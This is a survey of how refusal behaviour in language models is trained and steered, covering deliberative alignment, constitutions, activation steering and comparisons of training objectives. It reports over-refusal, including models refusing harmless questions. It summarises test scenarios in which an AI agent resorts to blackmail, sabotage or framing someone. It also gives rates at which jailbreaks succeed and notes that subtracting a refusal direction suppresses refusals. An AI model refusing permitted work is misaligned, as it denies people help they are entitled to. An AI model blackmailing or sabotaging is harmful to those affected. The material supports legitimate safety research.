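The method starts from a reasoning model trained without any safety data. For each safety-related request, the developers put the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt and have the model reason about it before responding. A judge model that can read the policy filters out poor examples. The developers then delete the policy from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples with SFT. Because the reasoning in these examples still refers to the policy, the model has to learn the policy's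 content to reproduce that reasoning. The developers then train the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward from a judge that can read the policy.

Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* sums up deliberative alignment as "constitutional AI + chain of thought", where a chain of thought is a model's written reasoning. In some of the experiments by Bai and colleagues, the judge reasoned about principles during training, whereas in deliberative alignment the finished model does so each time it handles a difficult request. In one published example, a user disguised a request for untraceable payments with a simple letter cipher. The o1 model decoded the request, reasoned that OpenAI's policy forbids help with breaking the law, and refused.

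In their introduction, reproduced in the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3*, Guan and colleagues also report that SFT on the reasoning gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety, and that reinforcement learning refines this reasoning. The short round of SFT in TARS served the same purpose as theirs.

SFT may produce most of a model's safety behavior in some pipelines. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers applied Google's SFT data to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining. The resulting models scored much like the finished products on a range of safety-related tests. However, this result is about Google's training data and can't show how much a judge with access to a policy adds.

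According to OpenAI, o1 resisted jailbreaks from StrongREJECT better than GPT-4o did and also refused fewer harmless XSTest questions. Improvement on both suggests that o1 was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just that its threshold for refusing had moved. But o1 was also a more capable model that reasoned before answering, so the improvement can't be attributed solely to its training on a written policy.

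#### Results in open models

STAR-1, the dataset that Jia and colleagues used for SFT, applies a similar idea to open models, with reasoning examples based on written safety policies. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused 36.4% of the harmless XSTest questions after training on STAR-1, up from 1.6%.

The same study included tests with harmful goals hidden in long texts. The STAR-1 model gave safe responses whenever it only had to retrieve the goal, but 45% of its responses were unsafe when it had to infer the goal from scattered fragments. It had become much more cautious about alarming wording without becoming reliable at recognizing harm that takes reasoning to find. The policies may not be the cause, since another safety-tuned version of the model, SafePATH, refused even more of the XSTest questions (41.2%)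 and gave fewer unsafe responses to the scattered goals (18%).

A model that learns to write policy-based reasoning may still not act on it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that models trained on the reasoning of larger ones remained less well aligned than their teachers and could keep unsafe behaviour from their base models. Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to consult rules too often. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) counters this by giving rarer kinds of action more weight in each update, so that the model learns to use rules selectively.

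In favour of this approach, *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports that training models to reason from guidelines made them more resistant to unfamiliar attacks. Testing whether this works better than training on plain refusals requires SFT comparisons that use the same requests for both.

### One request in both pipelines

The pyrotechnics question shows where a written principle can change the result.

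| Stage | Constitutional AI | Deliberative alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the examples | A principle guides the critique and revision | The system prompt contains the policy |
| SFT | The model imitates the revised response | The model imitates reasoning about the policy, then the response |
| Reinforcement learning | The reward reflects a judge's choices under various principles | The reward comes from a judge that can read the policy |
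| Use | The model responds without needing the principles | The model recalls the policy as it reasons |

In Constitutional AI, the helpful-only model would probably first give the exact electrical figures. If the principle concerns dangerous or illegal content, the critique is likely to flag the figures, and the revision may keep only general information. SFT then trains the model to respond that way. In the next stage, the judge might have to choose between this general answer and a refusal.

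Suppose that the judge prefers the refusal 70% of the time under a principle about avoiding harm, but only 30% of the time under one about being wise and friendly. If 12 of the 16 principles are cautious ones like the first, the judge prefers refusal 60% of the time on average. Over many similar requests, the preference model learns a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of refusing. With β = 0.5, a model that used to refuse half the time would then refuse 69% of the time. If only 4 of the 16 principles were cautious, it would refuse 31% of the time. These numbers are invented and leave out the reward for helpfulness, but they show how a change of wording in the constitution can move the boundary.

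In deliberative alignment, the policy affects the verdict through the model's reasoning. Suppose that this reasoning always concludes that a request is either allowed or forbidden. Then:

P(refuse) = P(forbidden) · P(refuse | forbidden) + P(allowed) · P(refuse | allowed)

If the model concludes 30% of the time that the pyrotechnics question is forbidden, and it refuses 95% of the time after that conclusion and 5% of the time after concluding that the question is allowed, its overall refusal rate is 32%. The developers might then rewrite the policy to permit figures that manufacturers already publish. After further training on new examples, the model might conclude only 10% of the time that the question is forbidden, which would reduce the refusal rate to 14%.

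Editing the document isn't enough, because the model relies on what it learned in training. A better policy also can't correct a model that doesn't act on its own conclusion. One Qwen3 model, for example, judged a story request acceptable and still refused it. Yuan and colleagues explain that the original method allowed the model only to comply or refuse, and that safe-completion training added the option of a partial answer.

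### Anthropic's constitution and Claude's refusals

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude is much longer than the 16 principles of 2022. In it, Anthropic treats needless refusal as having real downsides, not as a safe default, and asks Claude to imagine 1,000 users and choose the response that best serves all of them. Baseten (2026) kept this passage about the 1,000 users in an altered constitution that it used to compare training methods. Baseten considers its version to favour helping more than the original does, so the experiment doesn't replicate Anthropic's training.

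A small calculation shows what thinking about 1,000 users implies for dual-use requests. Suppose that an answer brings a benefit B to each honest user and causes a harm H through each malicious one, and that a fraction p of the users are malicious. Answering does more good than harm when:

(1 − p) · B > p · H, or p < B / (B + H)

If the harm is 100 times as large as the benefit, the model should answer as long as fewer than about 10 of the 1,000 users are malicious. If the harm and the benefit are equal, it should answer unless at least half the users are malicious. The threshold therefore depends on how serious the harm would be, and one possible malicious user isn't enough reason to refuse.

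In its system cards, Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, on harmless requests related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the outside testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Another outside tester, Artificial Analysis, saw about 8% of its tasks go to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead, most of them science questions.

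These findings are compatible, because they concern different subjects and because separate classifiers also block requests to Fable. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that the two are the same model, with classifiers added only to Fable. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards mistakenly block fewer legitimate uses than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more readily than Claude Opus 5's. A Fable user can't tell from a blocked request how the constitution has affected the model.

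Comparing models without these classifiers wouldn't isolate the constitution's effect either. In cybersecurity tests of the coding tool Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. This looks at least partly like a shift in the refusal threshold. A system card describes the result of the whole pipeline, so the cause could be pretraining, the example responses, the rewards or the constitution.

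### Do reasons generalize better than examples?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) varied the training data while keeping the starting model the same. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They used SFT for every dataset in the table, and the percentages are averages over three tests of this kind.

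| Training data | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| The same method with almost three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without the final rewrite | 19% |

To get responses that included reasons, the researchers added an instruction about values to the system prompt and removed it before training, much as OpenAI does with its policy. The reasons were in the response itself, since the model's private reasoning was switched off. The AI behaved well in both sets of scenarios, so the difference between 15% and 3% suggests that the explanations helped. The amount of data is unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers got similar results when they repeated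 some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples in each dataset.

The advice dataset contained ordinary conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. About 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The model trained on it also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training directly on scenarios resembling the test had not improved results on such assessments.

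It is harder to say how much of this came from the principles. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each response to fit the relevant section of the constitution, which it had just read. Leaving out this step raised misalignment from about 1% to 19%, but the benefit could have come from the constitution or from simply revising the response. Testing a rewrite that asked only for a better response would have separated the two. The researchers also tried several instructions about values and reported the best result, which probably makes the 3% figure somewhat optimistic. None of these tests measures refusals of borderline requests, so a model could improve on all of them while refusing more harmless questions.

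Other results in the study point to variety in the training data as a cause. Much of Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted of conversations without software tools. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts made misalignment fall faster, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. This change didn't alter the users' requests or add new principles. The result fits the finding by Rodríguez and colleagues that models refuse far less often when they have tools.

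Bai and colleagues had already found that critiquing answers before revising them made small models' revisions less harmful but made little difference for large models. The critiques were often inaccurate. In an example about stealing from a grocery shop, the fourth critique objected that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, though the request didn't mention children. The training data contained only the revisions, so this experiment tested whether critiques improve the training examples, not whether a model learns more from examples that include critiques.

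Training may be able to combine reasons with examples. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to reason about illustrative cases. This made them safer and reduced over-refusal on XSTest, and the paper concludes that varied cases generalize better than a fixed list of rules. A reasoned case shows how rules apply to a borderline request, which a model given only a list of rules may have to guess.

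Kutasov and colleagues tried many variants before arriving at their best datasets. Their success is good evidence that alignment training can carry over to very different situations, but weak evidence that training on a new set of principles will do so the first time.

The best evidence that the content of principles matters comes from Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents that discussed a written specification of the model's values. After identical fine-tuning, two models could adopt different values, depending on the specification in their documents. The study concerned values and the conduct of AI agents, but its design would also work well for studying refusals. Researchers could train two models on documents that draw the line for dual-use requests in different places, fine-tune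 both on the same refusals and answers, and then test them on the same borderline requests.

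## Steering activations instead of training weights

The methods described so far build the refusal boundary into the weights, so moving it again requires more training. With steering, anyone with access to the model's internals can move the boundary, or put it back, between requests.

### How one vector moves the boundary

Steering adds α times a vector v to the activation h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + α · v

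With the refusal direction as v, a positive α makes refusal more likely and a negative α makes it less likely.

Suppose that the log-odds of refusal depend linearly on the activation, so that adding one unit of v raises them by m. This is only an approximation, because the later layers aren't linear. The score-and-threshold model then becomes:

P(refuse | x) = σ(k · s(x) − b + α · m)

The boundary lies at a harm score of (b − α · m)/k, so it moves smoothly as α changes. With k = 10, b = 5 and m = 1, raising α from 0 to 2 lowers the boundary from 0.5 to 0.3. This has the same effect as lowering b to 3, so the model refuses both the pyrotechnics question and the harmless Python question more often. The term α · m is the same for every request, so it acts like a constant reward gap in reinforcement learning.

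Steering of this kind can't correct a model that ranks two requests wrongly. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request disguised as fiction 27% of the time (log-odds of −1) and a harmless question about killing an enemy in a video game 73% of the time (log-odds of +1). The table shows the effect of steering with m = 1 and α = 4 or −4.

| Steering | Disguised harmful request refused | Harmless game question refused |
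|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 73% |
| α = 4 on every request | 95% | 99% |
| α = −4 on every request | 1% | 5% |
| α = 4 only if a check finds the request harmful | 95% | 73% |
| α = 4 if the check finds it harmful, −4 if not | 95% | 5% |

If the same α is applied to both requests, the model remains more likely to refuse the harmless one, whatever the value of α. To discriminate better, the steering must depend on the input and use information that the refusal decision does not use. A check that ranked the two requests as the model already does would produce the same error. Many models do seem to contain such information, since Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of an instruction can indicate that it is harmful even when the model goes on to answer it.

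### Conditional activation steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added such a condition to the steering equation:

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

The condition vector c represents a class of requests, such as harmful ones, and proj_c h is the part of the activation that lies along it. The function sim is the cosine between that part and the whole activation. If the cosine passes a threshold θ, f equals 1 and the method adds the steering vector to the model's activations. Otherwise f equals 0 and the method leaves them unchanged.

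For v, the researchers combined each of 100 everyday instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers. Both sides of the contrast use the same instructions, so v should represent refusal rather than harm. For c, they contrasted 4,050 machine-written harmful requests with everyday instructions. A search then chose the layer and the value of θ that best separated the two groups. In Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 32 layers, the check happens at layer 7.

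The table gives refusal rates on 450 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 500 everyday instructions from Alpaca, along with the d′ and c values that follow from them. (This c is the criterion from signal detection theory, not the condition vector.)

| Model | Conditional steering | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | Off | 45.8% | 0.0% | 2.99 | 1.60 |
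| | On | 90.7% | 2.2% | 3.34 | 0.35 |
| OLMo SFT | Off | 53.1% | 5.2% | 1.70 | 0.77 |
| | On | 86.2% | 6.0% | 2.64 | 0.23 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | Off | 19.3% | 1.0% | 1.46 | 1.60 |
| | On | 83.3% | 2.4% | 2.94 | 0.51 |

All three models refused more often, but they also got better at distinguishing the two sets, most clearly Hermes 2 Pro. Without the condition, the same vector increased refusals indiscriminately. For example, a small Qwen model refused to name two countries that use the euro. With the condition, it answered, but wrongly gave the European Union as its first example.

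The test was easy for the condition. The harmful requests in the training and test sets covered the same 45 categories, and the harmless requests in both sets came from Alpaca. Alpaca's everyday instructions also lie far from the refusal boundary, so the results don't show whether the condition can separate a harmful request from a harmless one that sounds similar.

Conditions can also select topics. Lee and colleagues built condition vectors for hate speech, crime, sexual content, health and legal opinions, and combined them into rules, such as refusing any request about hate speech or law. Reversing the comparison with θ makes the model refuse everything outside a topic. The reversal worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which resemble other kinds of request more closely. Rules that add refusals in one area and remove them in another sometimes interfered with each other.

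*AlphaSteer* (2025) tries to protect ordinary requests without an on-off switch. It learns its steering under a null-space constraint meant to reduce the added vector to zero for harmless requests.

### Correcting over-refusal with steering and with ACTOR

Steering can also make a model refuse fewer harmless requests. SCANS, a method by Cao, Yang and Zhao, adds a fixed amount of the refusal direction for harmful requests and subtracts it for safe ones, much as in the last row of the two-request table. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead ablates a single vector to reduce false refusals. The size of the change varies by request because some activations extend further along the vector than others.

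Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Just Enough Shifts* that the right change to a model's activations differs between requests, and they train the weights to produce that change. Their method, ACTOR (Activation-Based Training for Over-Refusal Reduction), starts from a refusal direction R, the difference between a model's average activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless requests. They then took harmless requests that the model refused and subtracted increasing multiples of R from its activations until it answered. Requests whose activations extended further along R generally needed a larger subtraction.

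A linear boundary explains why. Suppose that the model refuses whenever R · a exceeds a threshold d, where a is the activation. The smallest change that brings a refused request to the boundary is:

Δa = (d − R · a) / ‖R‖² · R

If d = 1 and R has length 1, a request with R · a = 1.2 needs a shift of −0.2, while one with R · a = 2 needs a shift of −1. Applying the −1 shift to both requests would move the first five times as far as necessary.

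ACTOR approximates this with a target proportional to the activation's projection onto R:

target = a − α · proj_R(a) for harmless requests, and a + α · proj_R(a) for harmful ones

The loss is 1 minus the cosine between the model's activation and the target. With α = 1, the target for harmless requests would be the ablated activation. The best values of α were far smaller (0.0004 to 0.003), but ACTOR recomputes the targets before every update, so small shifts can add up. The proportional rule is only rough, since the correlation between the projection and the subtraction needed was 0.63, which means the projection accounts for about 40% of the variation.

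ACTOR trains a single layer and needs no example responses. Its training data consisted of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, 210 everyday requests and 100 borderline ones, 25 each from XSTest, OR-Bench's hard subset and two similar benchmarks, SCOPE and PHTest. Three passes through the data took 4 minutes for Llama 2 7B, compared with 15 minutes for SFT.

Dabas and colleagues compared ACTOR with SFT and with their own runs of the two steering methods. The table shows average over-refusal on five benchmarks, over-refusal on OR-Bench's hard subset alone, and refusals of harmful requests from AdvBench. The d′ values are rough because they combine the five-benchmark average with AdvBench.

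| Model | Method | Over-refusal, average | Over-refusal, OR-Bench hard | Harmful refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 38.5% | 70.6% | 99.6% | 3.0 |
| | SFT | 18.7% | 37.8% | 99.0% | 3.2 |
| | SCANS | 19.6% | 59.5% | 99.2% | 3.3 |
| | Vector ablation | 13.6% | 30.8% | 99.4% | 3.6 |
| | ACTOR | 9.3% | 23.7% | 99.0% | 3.7 |
| Gemma 7B | None | 28.2% | 34.3% | 94.0% | 2.1 |
| | SFT | 27.5% | 32.7% | 94.2% | 2.2 |
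| | SCANS | 36.5% | 29.1% | 93.7% | 1.9 |
| | Vector ablation | 24.4% | 25.8% | 91.0% | 2.0 |
| | ACTOR | 23.0% | 26.2% | 92.5% | 2.2 |

In Llama 2, ACTOR and vector ablation both removed most of the over-refusal while barely reducing refusals of harmful requests. The difference between their d′ values is too small to matter, since AdvBench has only about 500 requests and different responses to two or three of them would reverse it. In Gemma, none of the methods clearly improved discrimination. ACTOR and vector ablation mostly moved the threshold towards compliance, and SCANS made over-refusal worse on average.

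The comparison somewhat favours ACTOR. Its training data included borderline requests from four of the five benchmarks, whereas the direction for SCANS came from HEx-PHI and ordinary factual questions. SFT used a learning rate 100 times as high as ACTOR's, which may have worsened its results. But ACTOR's advantage doesn't depend on training with examples from every benchmark. When the only borderline examples were 25 XSTest questions, Llama 2's average over-refusal rate was still just 10.3%. The evidence on safety is weaker, because AdvBench's requests are overtly alarming and the researchers didn't report results on disguised harmful requests.

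Dabas and colleagues measured general ability only for ACTOR. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy went from 46.8% to 47.1% in Llama 2 7B, from 53.6% to 53.5% in Llama 2 13B, and from 50.9% to 51.3% in Gemma. Scores for multi-turn conversation fell by 0.07 points on a 10-point scale in Llama 2 7B and by 0.10 in Gemma.

### How steering acts inside the model

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how a refusal vector takes effect after it is added to a model's activations. They compared three vectors at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The first was a difference in means. They trained the second to make example responses more probable, as in SFT, and the third on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, as in preference optimization. The vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10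 and 0.42.

For each vector, the researchers looked for a circuit, a set of connections between the model's components that carries the steering effect. They estimated each connection's contribution by comparing its values with and without steering. About 10% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. About 90% or more of a smaller circuit's connections also appeared in a larger one, whichever vectors the two circuits came from.

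Cheng and colleagues also swapped circuits between vectors, because overlap alone doesn't prove that two circuits do the same job. A circuit found with one vector carried most of another's effect, while a random circuit twice the size carried less than 10%. Vectors from different objectives therefore seem to cause refusal through much the same mechanism, at least when they are applied at the same layer.

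Steering affects refusal partly through the attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head computes attention scores that set how much content it copies from each earlier token. Freezing the scores at their unsteered values tests whether steering works by changing which tokens the heads draw on. The table shows what share of 100 harmless requests steered models refused.

| Condition | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
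|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards refusal | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| With attention scores frozen | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| With copied content frozen | 43% | 1% | 51% |
| With the vector removed from the inputs to the feed-forward blocks | 71% | 47% | 38% |

Freezing the scores reduced the steering effect by an average of 8.83% across tests that used steering to induce or suppress refusals, and by about 6% in those that induced them. Freezing the copied content reduced the effect far more.

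This helps explain why one vector shifts the threshold for every request. An attention head multiplies what it copies by a fixed matrix, so the vector's direct contribution to the head's output points in the same direction for every request, and only its size varies. Cheng and colleagues translated these contributions into words, and for one head in Gemma the words included "prohibition" and "forbidding" for all three vectors. The feed-forward blocks aren't linear, so the total effect can still differ between requests. The study covers one concept and one layer per model, and it detected refusals of harmless requests by searching for phrases.

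### When DPO acts like a steering vector

If training objectives and steering vectors can cause refusal by the same route, training itself might amount to adding a vector. The case is clearest for DPO. When the two responses in a pair are single tokens, each step moves the last layer's activation h along the difference between their vectors, w₊ − w₋. If the same two tokens distinguish the responses to every request, every step moves h in the same direction, and training roughly produces:

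h_DPO(x) ≈ h₀(x) + α · d

Here h₀ is the activation before training and d is a fixed direction.

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this approximation in *D-STEER* by training Llama 2 7B with DPO on two general preference datasets. They averaged the change in the last layer's activation over many prompts to get a single vector. The changes for individual prompts were nearly parallel to this vector, with most cosine similarities well above 0.9. Subtracting the vector from the trained model's activations nearly restored its earlier behaviour, and adding it to the original model's activations reproduced much of the improvement.

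These experiments concern general helpfulness and harmlessness, not refusal in particular. They also measured activations in the last layer, which mainly determine the next token, so they can't rule out more varied changes in earlier layers.

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, accept this account for single tokens but explain when it doesn't imply a fixed direction. The vector w₊ − w₋ depends on the pair of tokens, so examples with different pairs needn't share a direction. For longer responses, the account holds exactly only at the first token where the two responses differ, because after that each response has its own context. The approximation also assumes that training changes the activations only slightly and that the desired behaviour corresponds to roughly one direction. A fixed direction can't produce behaviour that depends on context in arbitrary ways.

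Good refusal behaviour depends on context, so to satisfy balanced preference pairs, the model must move harmful and harmless requests in different directions. Suppose that refusals begin with "I" and answers with "Sure". DPO then pushes activations along w_I − w_Sure for harmful requests and in the opposite direction for harmless ones. If DPO could only add the same vector to every activation, the two pushes would partly cancel, and the remainder would shift the threshold. A fixed vector would explain why the balanced pairs of Zbib and colleagues moved thresholds without clearly improving discrimination, though refusal rates alone can't establish that one was responsible.

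Preference optimization can also produce the steering vector itself. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* and report that it is more precise than averaging activations. Jafari and colleagues replace the vector with small trained changes to the attention weights, so that the same change has different effects in different contexts. When they compared the resulting shifts with ordinary steering vectors for 150 concepts, the two agreed best for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, and less for changes such as how to frame an argument.

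### Where steering fails

Too large an α makes text incoherent. Raina and colleagues found that quality improved as they strengthened the added vector up to a moderate value, but beyond that the responses drifted from the user's request. Training towards a uniform shift can also make text incoherent. When Dabas and colleagues shifted the target for every request by the same multiple of R, the fine-tuned model wrote nonsense. Even with proportional targets, refusals of harmful requests fell quickly when α was raised too far.

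The choice of layer matters as much as the steering strength. Training Llama 2 7B with ACTOR at layer 13 reduced average over-refusal from 38.5% to 9.3%, but training at layer 5 or 25 left it above 38%. The best layer differs between models. Cheng and colleagues steered Gemma at layer 15, Llama at layer 12 and Qwen3 at layer 20, so settings that work for one model can't simply be reused for another.

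A vector can also depend heavily on the examples used to derive it. When Dabas and colleagues derived the ablation vector from OKTest, another set of harmless questions that sound alarming, instead of OR-Bench, Llama 2's average over-refusal rose from 13.6% to 36.1%, almost as high as without steering. Such a vector therefore needs testing on borderline requests from a different source than the examples used to derive it.

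How much steering reduces general ability depends on the method. Jafari and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering lowered scores on general benchmarks by 2% to 4%. Their own method changed MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point in each of seven models. The forum post *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* attributes much of the loss to steering every token equally. It proposes a form of conditional steering within a single response, which steers only the tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a learned boundary. The post also cites two evaluations in which prompting and fine-tuning worked better than steering.

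A model can become less safe without losing ability. Jafari and colleagues found that their method could weaken refusals of harmful requests even though the same models' knowledge scores hardly changed.

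## Comparing objectives on the same data, with their cost in ability

Most of the results so far come from papers that each tested one or two methods on their own models and data, so they can't show which objective works best. Comparing released models doesn't answer the question either, because developers rarely release two versions of a model that differ only in the objective.

Models that look alike before the last stage of training can respond to it differently. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of a model, "web" and "safety", that had seen different text at the end of pretraining but matched each other after SFT. DPO on the same general preference data then lowered the web version's refusal rate on harmful requests by 9.1 percentage points and the safety version's by 6.8. Someone who trained one version with DPO and the other with a different objective could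 mistake such a gap for an effect of the objective.

A matched comparison keeps the starting checkpoint, the requests, the amount of training, the tests and the judges the same. The responses are harder to match, because DPO and ORPO need a rejected response to each request and SFT doesn't use one. Some studies don't try to match them. *SafeEvo* (2026) trains with SFT on refusals from one dataset and with DPO on preference pairs from another. This suits its goal of comparing ways to update the weights, but its SFT and DPO results can't be compared with each other.

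Any choice of learning rate can also bias the comparison. A shared rate may suit one objective better than another, but if each objective has its own rate, the methods can also differ in how much tuning they received.

### SFT, reasoning and ORPO on three models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with SFT, reasoning-augmented SFT and ORPO. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 everyday prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 from the safety dataset BeaverTails. The reasoning-augmented version added reasoning written by GPT-4o before the responses. They aimed to match the training settings across objectives, and left out reinforcement learning because a model that trains on its own responses doesn't share the same data as the others.

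They measured attack success on 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak and 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, using Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. The StrongREJECT prompts came in seven forms, one direct and six disguised, with 60 prompts in each. They measured over-refusal by searching the responses to XSTest's 250 harmless questions for refusal phrases. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the WildJailbreak and XSTest columns. These values are rough because the calculation counts every response without harmful content as a refusal.

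| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attack success | StrongREJECT attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% | – |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% | −0.19 |
| | Reasoning-augmented SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% | 0.30 |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% | 1.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% | – |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 0.50 |
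| | Reasoning-augmented SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 2.70 |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 2.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% | – |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% | 0.06 |
| | Reasoning-augmented SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% | 1.05 |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% | 1.35 |

The table omits d′ for the untrained models because a base model's harmless responses are often not refusals at all.

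Plain SFT was worst at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in all three models. ORPO had lower rates of both errors than SFT everywhere, although the intervals for Gemma's over-refusal overlap. Adding reasoning reduced over-refusal in every model. It also reduced attack success on StrongREJECT in Llama and Gemma, but it clearly helped against WildJailbreak only in Gemma. Reasoning also improved the trade-off in the TARS experiment.

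Much of the difference between ORPO and reasoning-augmented SFT is in the threshold for refusing. In Gemma, the threshold c was −0.67 after ORPO and 1.06 after reasoning-augmented SFT. The ORPO model resisted nearly all the jailbreaks but refused almost a third of the harmless questions. The reasoning model refused two of the 250 harmless questions but gave harmful answers to more than a third of the jailbreaks.

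ORPO's advantage over SFT may come partly from its data. To get rejected responses, Nguyen and colleagues matched their 4,000 safety prompts with the original BeaverTails dataset, which gave a training set of 11,179 prompts. ORPO may therefore have had nearly three times as much safety data as SFT, and it is unclear whether its set included any everyday instructions. Running SFT on the preferred responses from the same 11,179 examples would separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the data.

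The phrase search is a further weakness, since reasoning can change how a model words a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues chose it because Llama Guard labels a needless refusal as safe and so can't detect over-refusal. They also ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice under the same conditions, and the responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

#### Refusal directions and circuits

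For each trained model, the researchers computed a difference-in-means refusal direction from 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. In Gemma's later layers, the cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72.

They interpret this as a distinct way of computing refusals that models learn from reasoning examples. A simpler explanation is possible for Gemma and Qwen. After reasoning-augmented SFT, these models generate reasoning before responding, so whether they will refuse may not yet be determined at the end of the prompt.

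To find the components that affect refusal, the researchers patched activations from harmless prompts into runs on harmful ones and calculated:

effect = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful)

L is the score of the most probable refusal token minus that of the most probable compliance token. An effect of 1 means the replacement fully reproduces the harmless case, and 0 means it changes nothing. A positive effect indicates that the component promotes refusal, and a negative effect indicates that it suppresses refusal.

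| Model | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | One attention head suppresses refusal (−0.33) | One feed-forward block dominates (+0.90) | Effects spread across feed-forward blocks |
| Gemma | Similar effects throughout (+0.24 to +0.47) | Uneven feed-forward blocks (−0.44 and +0.25) | Similar effects throughout (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen | Feed-forward blocks promote refusal | One feed-forward block suppresses it (−0.36) | Feed-forward blocks promote refusal (up to +0.48) |

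The circuits depend on the model as well as the objective. The rankings of Gemma's components after SFT and ORPO were also unstable. Resampling the prompts produced rankings whose average correlation with the original was only 0.45 for SFT and 0.39 for ORPO, compared with 0.93 for reasoning-augmented SFT.

Nguyen and colleagues connect these circuits to weaknesses against particular attacks. Role-play prompts succeeded 65% of the time against Llama after SFT, where an attention head had the largest effect, and almost never after ORPO. Qwen, which relies on feed-forward blocks, resisted role-play prompts better but was weaker against encoded requests. The evidence is a pattern across nine trained models, with 60 prompts per attack, and the researchers didn't test whether changing a circuit changes the weakness.

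#### Steering the trained models

The researchers then steered each model towards refusal at its "recognition" layers, where the refusal direction was largest relative to the activations, and at its "execution" layers, where patching had the greatest effect. The table shows results on 250 WildJailbreak requests and 200 MMLU questions, before steering and at a steering strength of 20.

| Model and training | Layers steered | Attack success | MMLU accuracy |
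|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, reasoning-augmented SFT | Recognition | 36.0% to 17.2% | 43.0% to 42.5% |
| | Execution | 38.0% to 32.8% | 41.0% to 40.5% |
| Qwen, SFT | Recognition | 32.8% to 5.6% | 59.0% to 30.0% |
| | Execution | 31.2% to 20.4% | 58.5% to 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | Recognition | 16.4% to 7.6% | 49.5% to 34.0% |
| | Execution | 18.8% to 8.4% | 57.0% to 56.5% |

Steering at the recognition layers usually reduced attack success more than steering at the execution layers, but in Qwen it also destroyed much of the model's ability. For Qwen after ORPO, steering at the execution layers reduced attack success just as much, with almost no loss of ability. In Llama, steering at a strength of only 10 reduced MMLU accuracy to between 0% and 4% under every objective.

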